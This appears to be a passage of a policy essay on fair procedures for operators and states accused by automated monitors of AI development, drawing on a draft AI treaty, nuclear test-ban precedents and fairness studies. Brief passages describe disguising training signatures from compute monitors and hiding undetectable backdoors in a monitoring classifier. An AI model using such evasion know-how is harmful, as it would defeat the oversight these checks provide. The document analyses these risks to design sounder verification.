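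Outside support may matter as much as money. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. Organisations often denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted ways to complain or made small concessions to gain time. The paper recommends that challengers document the harm early and argue from procedural rights instead of treating the matter only as a technical dispute. A flagged researcher would therefore first ask whether the inspectorate gave reasons and had a person review the flag, because a missing review is much easier to prove than an error inside a classifier. The cases are well-documented public disputes, so they show how organisations respond under pressure but are weak evidence of the chances of someone whose case never reaches the news.

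### Interviews, reports and job records

Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and both work only if people can speak without ruining themselves. A routine interview may turn into an interrogation when an answer sounds suspicious. The inspector should then stop, tell the researcher what the suspicion is, and let them bring a lawyer. Without that rule, careful researchers would say as little as possible in every interview, and inspectors would learn less from honest researchers.

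People who report their own mistakes need protection. If the owner of 16 H100s crosses the approval threshold by accident, and reporting it brings the same penalty as hiding it, the owner will probably delete the logs. A rule could waive the penalty for anyone who reports an accidental breach within, say, two weeks and hands over the records. The waiver should apply only once or twice per person, so that nobody can abuse it by repeatedly claiming accidents. Colleagues who report a suspicion in good faith should be protected even if they turn out to be wrong, but those who knowingly invent one should not.

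Employment tracking would create a record that remains after the case closes. The monitor might flag a researcher just for moving from a large laboratory to a small start-up, and a future employer who heard about the flag might hire someone else without saying why. The researcher would have no decision to appeal. When specialists dismiss a flag, the inspectorate should remove it from the researcher's employment file and tell everyone who received it that it was dismissed. The inspectorate would still need to keep an anonymous copy to measure how often its monitor is wrong.

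## When the accused is a state

An accused government can afford lawyers and engineers, but often no court can make its accuser show the evidence or withdraw the charge. The accuser is another government, possibly a military rival. Articles X to XII of the MIRI draft set out how such a dispute would proceed.

### The first six days

If a foreign government's software mistakes a weather-forecasting computer for an undeclared AI cluster, that government notifies the accused state under Article XI. It also informs the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the coalition's technical body. The accused state has 36 hours from receiving the notice to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can take the matter to the council, which may ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.

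Article XI does not list what the notice must contain, so the accuser could send one sentence with no site, date or data. If the notice names the building under suspicion, the accused government can probably answer in five days by opening the building and producing the computer's job records. But if the accusation is only that it is hiding "undeclared chips", it can't answer at all, because no government can show that it has none anywhere.

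The accused state may not get the five days. Article X lets any party request a challenge inspection on "credible information about dangerous AI activities" without first asking for an explanation. Once the council approves the request, the accused has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

The draft gives the accused some protections. Both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspectors. The technical body lists candidates in advance so that neither side can stall for long by rejecting everyone. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement.

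If the council decides that the state broke the agreement, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include force. The articles set no standard of proof or deadline for this decision, and they do not provide for a hearing, written reasons or an appeal. They also do not require the council to clear a state when inspectors find nothing, so the accuser's intelligence agencies could still list the weather service as a suspect after it passes its inspection.

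### Two states with a veto

Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory and any finding or penalty against themselves. Other states can request inspections but have no vote, although the council may invite some of them to its debates. Article X also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. It has no such duty to anyone else, so the two could judge an accused third state on evidence that it has never seen.

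Scher and colleagues argue that the structure reflects where power lies, and that strong states will join only an agreement that suits their security interests. The nuclear test ban gives this some support. Its inspections need 30 votes from a 51-member council in which no state has a veto, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. But the Chemical Weapons Convention gives no state a veto over inspections either, and both countries joined it in 1997. This counterexample is weakened by the fact that no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so neither country has had to accept one.

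The veto matters more at undeclared sites, where a secret project would be, than at declared data centres, which are monitored continuously anyway. It can also hurt an innocent state that uses it. If China wrongly suspected an American military site and the United States blocked the inspection to protect unrelated secrets, China would still be suspicious, and Article XII would let China act alone.

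The consensus rule protects other states only if a council member is friendly to them. If the United States accused a close partner of China, China could stop the inspection whether or not the charge was true. If the two members agreed to an inspection, the accused state could not stop it.

### Force first, review afterwards

Under Article XII of the draft agreement, a state may take Protective Actions when it has "credible evidence" that another state or group is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The actions may include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate. They should normally follow sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but don't have to in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The acting state doesn't need the council's approval. It publishes a statement of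 its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and the other parties agree not to retaliate.

A definition in Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the draft's limits is aimed at superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An accuser therefore has to show only that the training run was too large. If a state's scientists miscounted and trained a protein model with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the draft would treat them as trying to build superintelligence, and it does not mention any way to rebut the presumption.

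The actions must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the accused verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant hardware, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. An innocent state has no forbidden activity to end, so unless the coalition promptly certifies that there is none, the state can meet one of these conditions by itself only by giving up its chips.

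The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. But the council needs consensus, so it could not find against the United States or China without that country's vote.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit conditions deter cheating and may restrain abuse. They hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. An additional rule would help an innocent state without giving up the threat of force. If a government opened a site to inspectors, nobody could attack the site until the inspectors had reported. A guilty state might open a site to gain time, so the protection should last only a few days and apply only while the inspectors can confirm that the chips are switched off.

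### Acting on ambiguous findings

When evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the verifier first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts that deals with ambiguities as they arise. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a commission in 1972. When Soviet officials complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, the Americans explained that the shelters protected construction work from the weather, and they later halved the shelters' size, so neither side had to accuse the other in public.

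If talking does not settle the matter, the verifier concentrates on the suspicious part. It might interview more staff, sample more chips or re-run more of the work. International nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount all the material at a plant.

The next step is to give up some secrecy. A verification test would normally reveal only whether the work complied, but the two sides could let it reveal more, up to a few kilobytes. They could also let people, not just programs, look at the records. The accused state's own employees, who already have access and might report what they find, would look first. The verifier's staff would read the code only later. This order suits an innocent state because the state reveals only as much as is needed to settle the doubt. Pauses and partial penalties come last.

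The paper also considers a state that refuses to cooperate. A treaty could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do, or make the refusal itself a breach. The second option seems fairer, because a state may have military reasons for keeping foreigners out.

### How test-ban monitors handle automatic alarms

Nuclear-test monitoring is the closest precedent for automated detection between states. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the planned 337 facilities are certified. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material.

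The CTBTO's computers in Vienna match signals from different stations and publish lists of probable events within hours. Analysts then review the last automatic list, correcting times and locations, adding events that the software missed and deleting those that never happened. They have typically deleted about half of its entries, according to research by Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues in the early 2010s. Most of the deleted entries were chance combinations of unrelated signals. If the CTBTO had published them as suspected explosions, it would have accused innocent states every day.

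The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves its member states, not the organisation that monitors for tests, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Every member state can obtain the recordings as well as the analysts' bulletin, so an accused state can analyse the same data as its accuser, and so can a third country with no stake in the dispute.

Sometimes the monitors can clear a state. After two tremors in Iran on 5 October 2024, social media users claimed that Iran had tested a nuclear bomb. The CTBTO analysed recordings from more than 25 stations and found both events consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area. The CTBTO's head was still rejecting the rumour in 2026, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

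If the treaty came into force, a state could also ask for an on-site inspection, using data from the network, its own intelligence or both. The council would have to vote on the request within 96 hours. If the accused state were asked for an explanation, it would have 48 hours to give one. That is less than half the time the MIRI draft allows, but the state would already have the seismic data.

### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

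On 16 August 1997, instruments recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had tested nuclear weapons. Russia had signed the test ban the year before. CIA analysts initially told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported that US officials publicly described "a seismic event with explosive characteristics" but said they had reached no conclusions. Russia's atomic energy minister called it an ordinary earthquake, and Russia demanded an apology.

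Richards and Kim (1997) wrote in *Nature* that seismologists had, within days, placed the event of 16 August 1997 under the Kara Sea, where it could only have been an earthquake. Compression waves (P) travel faster than shear waves (S), so the delay between them at a station gives the distance to the source. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* compares the delays with those from past nuclear tests and finds that the tremor happened at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. Explosions mostly push outwards, so their P waves are strong relative to their S waves. In the August event, the ratio of P to S wave strength matched that of earthquakes.

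Officials took much longer to accept this. Some still called the event unresolved in late September, and the CIA did not publish an independent panel's conclusions until 4 November, 80 days after the tremor. According to the CIA statement, the tremor was "almost certainly" unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear, but experts could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) puts it 130 kilometres from the site. A Washington Post article, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, quoted a Pentagon official who thought it was an earthquake. It also reported that some officials and scientists blamed the delay partly on distrust of Russia and partly on the CIA's reluctance to admit a mistake.

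The instruments had worked properly, but the analysts wrongly linked the tremor to weapons-related experiments at the test site that same week. The CIA had evidence of those experiments, and the panel agreed that they had taken place, so a tremor nearby seemed to confirm what the analysts already suspected. Analysts could make the same mistake about a state whose power readings look odd in the month when its government recruits AI researchers.

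Russia was cleared mainly because people outside both governments had the recordings and knew how to read them. Under an AI treaty, outside experts could do the same only if they had access to the power readings and the monitor's output. The readings could reveal commercial or military activity, so a treaty might give them to a panel of experts from states outside the dispute.

### Lop Nor, 2020

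In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, alleged that China had muffled the blast, according to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*. Christopher Yeaw, another senior official there, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded 720 kilometres away in Kazakhstan and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* also reports that China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

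On 6 February the CTBTO stated that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later it added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear explosion (about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3% of the Hiroshima bomb), so it could not assess their cause with confidence. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, although estimated locations for such faint events may be very inaccurate.

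Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, sets out three possibilities for an alleged explosion: it was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. The alleged use of decoupling makes these hard to tell apart. In decoupling, the tester sets off the device in a large underground chamber that weakens the shock wave, so a hidden test and a small natural tremor would both produce a faint signal. An accuser can then treat weak evidence as a sign of skilful concealment.

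The same reasoning would threaten an honest data centre operator. Kimpson and colleagues showed that operators can disguise the rhythm of training, so an inspectorate could treat a weak or even missing rhythm as a sign of disguised training. To avoid this, the accuser has to estimate how often innocent sites produce an equally weak signal. If they often do, the signal adds little to the case.

The delay also made the charge harder to refute, because more than five years had passed and the radioactive gases that inspectors would look for decay within weeks or months. An AI treaty could require an accuser to come forward within, say, 60 days of receiving the data, and require operators to keep records for at least that long.

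No inspection is possible because the tools for settling such disputes become available only when the treaty enters into force. The United States and China have discussed American doubts in confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On 30 September, seven months after Yeaw had all but ruled out other explanations, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled blasts and refine its algorithms, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*.

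### Safeguards against abusive requests

A hostile government could request inspections to spy on a rival or disrupt its work. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention expected this and included safeguards in its rules on challenge inspections. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. If the council later finds that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it can consider making the accuser pay for it.

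| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban (not in force) | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request for clarification | 10 days | 48 hours | 5 days |
| Vote on an inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | 30 of 51 council members must approve | The United States and China must both approve |
| Possible cost of an abusive request | Paying for the inspection | Paying for it, and losing the right to request inspections or sit on the council for a time | None stated |

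Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections in their draft treaty on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft lets a single council member block an inspection, whereas the convention requires wide support to block one. The convention's rule would work better for an AI treaty, because an inspection is also the quickest way for an innocent state to clear itself. An accused state should be able to invite inspectors without a vote.

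The convention also lets the accused state protect secrets unrelated to the charge, under an arrangement called managed access. The state may cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. At the weather centre, inspectors could count the chips, trace the network cables and re-run a sample of forecasts without entering the military rooms next door.

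Agreeing on these arrangements takes time. Under the convention, the accused may have up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them inside. The MIRI draft allows 24 hours from the council's decision. A guilty state could use the longer period to wipe its machines, though it could hardly remove thousands of chips with guards at every exit. One compromise would be to admit inspectors within 24 hours to seal the chips and make encrypted copies of the logs, then negotiate everything else.

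### The documents Iran did not receive

In 2005 the United States showed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, documents that seemed to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. American intelligence had obtained them from a laptop. The agency asked Iran to explain them. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it had not received copies. In a May 2008 report, the agency admitted that it had seen some of the documents but did not have them, so it could not hand them over. In 2009 its director general urged the states that had supplied the material to let him share more of it, because their refusal was delaying his investigation.

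Secret evidence can be true. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of work relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. But for years Iran could dismiss the charge without answering its details, because evidence had been withheld from it. Withholding evidence can therefore help a guilty state as well as prevent an innocent one from pointing out errors.

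Inspectors can check an accusation against a state if they have the documents behind it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA received the supporting letters in February 2003, compared them with genuine papers from Niger's government, and told the Security Council on 7 March, 13 days before the invasion, that the letters were not authentic.

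An accused state could easily meet the same refusal under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues suggest the coalition could borrow a rule from intelligence alliances. Under this rule, nobody may pass on shared material without permission from the agency that supplied it, which makes agencies more willing to share. To keep that benefit, the coalition could appoint a reviewer like the Security Council's Ombudsperson, who would see the originals and disregard any document the accuser withheld.

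### How much proof an accusation needs

International courts have asked for more proof when the charge is more serious. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain sued Albania after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay the mines, because so grave a charge required more certainty than Britain's evidence provided. It still held Albania liable, because Albania watched the channel so closely that nobody could have mined it without its knowledge. The court reasoned that a state's control over its territory can prevent its accusers from obtaining direct proof, so they may rely more on indirect evidence, as long as that evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

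An AI accusation would often raise the same problem, because the accused government controls the site. Under the court's sensible compromise, accusers could argue from power readings and satellite pictures, but the accused wouldn't have to prove its innocence merely because the site is on its territory.

The International Court of Justice was equally strict about evidence when a state had used force. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States defended its attacks on Iranian platforms in 1987 and 1988 partly by arguing that an Iranian mine had hit one of its warships. The court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not accept the attacks as self-defence. The MIRI draft's "credible evidence" standard is lower, and practically the same as the "credible information" that justifies an inspection.

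Governments that publicly blame others for cyberattacks have no agreed standard of evidence. A UN expert group wrote in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated". American and British government lawyers later argued that international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr proposed in 2020 that it should require enough detail for others to cross-check the charge. As governments fear, that much detail would sometimes expose their sources.

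Two cases support Eichensehr's view. When the FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014 for hacking Sony Pictures, it published little technical detail, and many security researchers doubted the charge. In 2018 prosecutors set out the evidence in a 179-page complaint, which persuaded most of the doubters. That same year, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics with malware that contained traces pointing to North Korea. Independent researchers examined the code and found that someone had planted the traces, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

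An accuser has less excuse for acting on uncertain evidence in an AI dispute than after a cyberattack. After a cyberattack, the hard question is usually who did it, and there is often nowhere to send an inspector. The location of a suspected data centre is known, and the question is what its chips were doing.

In the worked example of 1,000 data centres, a flag had a 26% chance of being true, so the odds of guilt start at 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. New evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accused is guilty divided by the probability if it is innocent. The likelihood ratio needed to reach a given level of confidence is therefore the odds at that level divided by 0.35.

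| Chance of guilt required | Likelihood ratio that the extra evidence must have |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 3 |
| 75% | About 9 |
| 95% | About 54 |
| 99% | About 280 |

Suppose an intelligence agency would hear about a real secret training project half the time. For its report to raise confidence in the accusation to 95%, the agency would have to receive false reports about fewer than one in 100 innocent sites. Its report must also be independent of the monitor's flag. If an agent repeats a rumour started by the monitor's alarm, the accuser counts the same evidence twice.

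A reviewed flag at 26% is enough for an inspection, because an inspection does limited harm and can clear the accused. Sanctions and the loss of hardware should need about 75%. Force should need at least 95% and evidence from inside the site, unless the accused refuses to admit inspectors.

Waiting for 95% could be fatal if superintelligence is as dangerous as the draft's supporters believe, but an attacker acting on a 26% chance would be wrong about three times in four, and the accused might have nuclear weapons. The accused would also have good reason to leave the treaty, although the draft would still allow Protective Actions against it after it left.

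Refusing an inspection should raise suspicion, though innocent states sometimes refuse. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for years, and after the 2003 invasion American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Saddam Hussein told his FBI interrogator that he had feared looking weak to Iran.

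## Whether an accusation made by a machine can be legitimate

A government that turns inspectors away may object to its accuser as much as to the accusation. Whether an accusation is accurate, whether the body making it has the right to do so, and whether the accused has reason to accept it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A monitor could be right about a data centre whose owner never agreed to monitoring. A treaty body with full legal authority could rely on a monitor that is wrong three times out of four. If that body kept its evidence secret, the accused would have little reason to accept even a correct finding, because a wrongly accused party would have received the same letter.

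### Flags, findings and verdicts

Governments already use AI at different stages of enforcement. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the law professor Aziz Huq's distinction between targeting, where software helps decide whom to investigate, and adjudication, where its output replaces a judge's decision. She adds forensic uses, such as software that analyses breath-alcohol levels, where the machine supplies evidence and a person may still decide whether someone broke the law.

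A monitor of AI development could issue automated flags, findings or verdicts. A flag would direct inspectors to activity they should examine. A finding would state that a named party broke a rule, without a person reviewing it first. A verdict would also impose the penalty. Chips that slow down unless they receive a signed licence come close to automated verdicts, since the owner loses computing power without any official having decided the case.

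| Output | Accuracy | Authority | What the accused needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Can be low if the only result is a check | A public rule on what the monitor may watch | A record of the flag, and its removal if the check finds nothing |
| Finding | High, on work like the accused's own | A law or treaty that lets this body make findings | Notice, the evidence, and someone able to weigh evidence that the monitor never saw |
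| Verdict | Higher still, and the penalty must be reversible | Explicit consent to automatic penalties | All of the above, and an official with the power to undo the penalty at once |

An automated finding is easiest to defend when the rule concerns exactly what the instrument measures, as with a speed camera and a speed limit. A power meter doesn't measure FLOP, so a finding that a run exceeded a computation cap would need further evidence even if the meter and its software worked perfectly. A tamper-proof counter inside each chip would come much closer to measuring what the cap limits. No instrument measures whether a paper breaks a research ban, so a person should always make that finding.

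### Whether automation removes the safeguards

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation weakens two sets of safeguards. An American agency that makes a rule must normally publish a draft and consider comments. When it applies the rule to someone, it often must give that person a hearing. A programmer who translates the rule into code can change its meaning without public comment, and the software then applies the altered rule to everyone without a hearing. In Colorado, programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to test such software publicly, keep an audit trail, and make hearing officers explain how much they had relied on it.

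Her argument applies even more strongly to a monitor that learns from examples. Suppose a treaty bans "frontier AI research", and contractors label 10,000 papers as banned or permitted to train a classifier. The labels then determine what the ban means in practice. A student could read the treaty carefully and still not know the rule the classifier enforces.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were more optimistic in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They examined American law on delegated power, due process, discrimination and transparency, and concluded that agencies could lawfully use machine learning if they did so responsibly. People still choose an algorithm's goal. The Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs the risk of a wrong decision, so an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials should pass more easily. An agency can also disclose an algorithm's purpose, data and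 test results without explaining every step of its calculations.

This argument works well when an agency has measured its algorithm's errors on real cases and answers to a legislature and courts. Nobody has measured the errors of AI-development monitors at real commercial sites, and the coalition in the MIRI draft treaty would answer to no court. The test also depends on the individual's interest and the value of extra safeguards, so accuracy alone can't satisfy it.

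### The right to a human decision

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) found the case for such a right weak. Human judges are also biased and opaque, and he wrote that their discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". He thought people would gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system properly tested for errors and bias. Software is easier to test than a judge, because a researcher can give it the same case twice and change only the defendant's race, which nobody can reliably do with a person.

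The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best reason to resist this conclusion. He held that a hearing differs from other ways of making decisions because it lets the affected party take part by "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments". Taking part in this way is pointless if the decider can't respond to reasons. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, adds that hearings respect people by recognizing that they have their own view of how a rule applies to them.

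A monitor has fixed inputs, which is a practical problem for an accused data centre. A classifier that takes only power data as input can't use an operator's statement that it was running a weather model, however accurate the classifier is on average. The operator therefore needs the case decided by someone or something that can consider new kinds of evidence. At present that means a person, though a capable AI model might eventually do it too. Even then, there would be a reason to have an official sign the decision, because the accused can sue an official and a government can dismiss one.

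A right to a human decision gives the accused little protection if the person just approves the machine's output, as reviewers often do when they have only the evidence the machine used. The right can also delay a decision that favours the accused. If a monitor clears an operator, the inspectors need not wait for a human signature before leaving.

### Contestation and mass decisions

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as the belief of those subject to power that it is exercised rightfully. On this view, a monitor could be accurate and still lack legitimacy. Abiri asks for rules made in institutions that people already recognise, reasons they can follow, and a real chance to challenge decisions. The challenge should go to an impartial reviewer with a published deadline and guaranteed access to the records, and a missed deadline shouldn't count as a rejection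 of the challenge. Reviewers also have to be able to change the outcome, because if appeals never succeed, people learn that the procedure is for show.

Abiri also holds that legitimacy is local, and that people in different countries rarely recognise a single global set of rules. This is a problem for a treaty because a worldwide monitor would look foreign almost everywhere. One answer is for a national body to hear the first appeal under its own country's law, while every country uses the same technical tests. But national bodies might protect their own companies, so other states would need a way to appeal against lenient decisions.

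In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that governments need experts to regulate complex technology, but courts and the public struggle to check the experts' work, and the procedures added to compensate pile up. Changing one number in an American air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks agencies could use AI to process masses of claims, while courts, legislators and the public use it to test the agencies' reasoning. In return, an agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each system, and would need a new procedure when an update amounted to a change in the rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

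With AI help, an accused company with three weeks to answer the European Commission could search months of meter readings in an afternoon, and a researcher without a lawyer could at least find the weak points in the case file. But courts that defer to audits might trust a well-audited monitor even on a workload that the audit left out. The accused should be able to overcome that deference by showing that the audit didn't cover work like theirs.

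Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies consider from the start whether to use an automated system at all, and that they stay able to abandon it if people cannot challenge its decisions. They treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign that the system is flawed. An inspectorate that had built its whole operation around one monitor would find that monitor very hard to abandon.

### Experiments on perceived fairness

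If accused parties care mainly about having a human judge, a better machine procedure won't help much. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this on Americans. In the first study, 1,710 people each read one story about a man who lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was refused bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The study randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second study with 5,086 people used only the bail story.

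| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, first study | Effect on rating, second study |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second study, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised fairness ratings by about as much as using an algorithm lowered them. Participants therefore rated an algorithm that offered both as no less fair than a human judge who offered neither. They rated a human judge who offered both as fairer still. The drop in ratings from using an algorithm is also modest compared with other differences. In the first study, people who read about a human sentencing John rated the procedure about 1.4 points higher than people who read about a human arbitrator refusing him a refund.

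Chen and colleagues also asked what explained the gap. Participants' belief that the algorithm was less accurate accounted for about 29% of it, and their belief that it was less thorough for 27%. The belief that it understood John less well accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had less of a voice for 2%. These shares rest on a statistical assumption that the researchers call strong and can't verify. If they are roughly right, better evidence of accuracy would persuade many doubters. But every story already described the decision-maker as highly accurate, and some participants evidently didn't believe this of the algorithm. An inspectorate whose flags were 26% correct would find it harder to persuade people.

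Reasons written for the particular person also help. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that sufficiently individual reasons largely closed the fairness gap between humans and AI in three kinds of public decision. The study had 4,250 participants, which makes it fairly strong evidence about first impressions. A regulator could easily apply this by naming the dates and readings behind each flag instead of sending everyone the same paragraph.

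All these participants judged other people's cases, and most of them assessed a neutral decision-maker, while a monitor is an accuser. Someone who has just lost access to a data centre may react differently. There is little direct evidence. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed research on AI in UK justice and found no study of how AI affected the people whose cases it had helped to decide. The evaluations looked at the staff who operated the systems.

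### Why public acceptance does not settle the matter

The same research group later ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). Adding a human judge who saw the algorithm's recommendation but had the final say removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human judge barely examined the case. A smaller experiment with 264 people, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), also found that people viewed decisions made jointly by a human and an AI much like human ones.

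In the worked example of 1,000 data centres, the monitor raises about 495 flags a year, and 365 of them are false. Suppose an official spends one minute on each flag and confirms them all. The public would probably rate this procedure as fair as a purely human one, even though the official would have made 365 false accusations. The public might give the same rating to an official who spent a day on each flag and cleared half of the false ones. A regulator therefore can't use public ratings to choose between the two procedures. The researchers call the danger "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

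Acceptance also varies between groups. Human review closed the whole gap for White and conservative participants but only part of it for Black liberals, who may have had better reasons to doubt that a judge's presence makes a procedure fair. An AI treaty would have a similar problem on a larger scale, because nearly everyone surveyed would be certain never to face an accusation. A large majority could therefore approve a procedure that treated a few hundred operators badly.

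People can make the opposite mistake and reject a sound procedure because a machine is involved. An essay in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges compute and don't deliberate, so they can't reproduce the feeling that someone has listened to an argument. That is a fair point about what a hearing means to people, but it doesn't show that a judge who listens decides more cases correctly.

A regulator could test the procedure itself by asking 50 operators it has already inspected and cleared to undergo mock accusations, without telling the reviewers which cases are mock. If 45 clear themselves in time, the procedure works reasonably well for innocent parties with good records. If only 20 do, it needs fixing, whatever an opinion poll finds. Volunteers would probably have better records than most operators, so the success rate in real cases would be lower.

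### Who trains, owns and updates the monitor

Hearing procedures can't fully correct for a monitor that treats one side's operators worse than the other's. The bias could be unintended. Most of the published tests on real chips used Nvidia hardware, so nobody knows how often the same detectors would wrongly flag a site that uses Chinese-made chips. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% a day at sites with familiar chips and 0.4% at the others, and there were 500 innocent sites of each kind, the monitor would raise about 180 false flags a year against the first group and 730 against the second. Officials in the second group's country would reasonably suspect bias, even if every error were unintentional.

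Private ownership of a monitor creates another conflict of interest. Katyal describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after the state's contractor began using its own algorithm. When she challenged the cut, a court found that the contractor had given no information about the algorithm's factors and no reasons specific to her case. An AI company that supplied a monitor for research bans would have a further interest, because it would be reading its competitors' code. The regulator could prevent this by running the software on its own machines, but the supplier would still have chosen what the software flags as suspicious.

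The monitor's owner can keep changing the rule by updating the monitor. If a supplier lowers the alarm threshold overnight, an operator can be accused the next day for work that had passed before the change. Caputo's proposed trigger for new procedures would cover a change like this. The inspectorate could first run the new version on last year's readings and publish how many more sites it would have flagged in each country. Waiting for that comparison would delay urgent fixes, so the inspectorate might use a new version to flag sites at once, but not to support a finding until the comparison was public.

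Rival states would probably not accept a monitor that one of them had trained. They could build one together and approve every version, but inspecting the finished software isn't enough. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. A state could use such a backdoor to hide its own training runs from the monitor. A simple published formula, such as the path score that Kimpson and colleagues use, leaves much less room to hide anything. A slightly less accurate monitor that both sides can check may therefore be better.

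The two sides could also share the meter readings and each run their own software on them, as members of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system can do with its recordings. Each side would have to trust the meters but not the other's classifier. A flag from only one side's software would justify questions, and a flag from both would justify an inspection. Both could still be wrong about lawful work that resembles training, since every classifier so far has mistaken such work for training. Smaller countries might be unable to build a monitor, and the MIRI draft would give them no vote on the council, so they would need help from neutral experts.

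### The copying accusations of 2026

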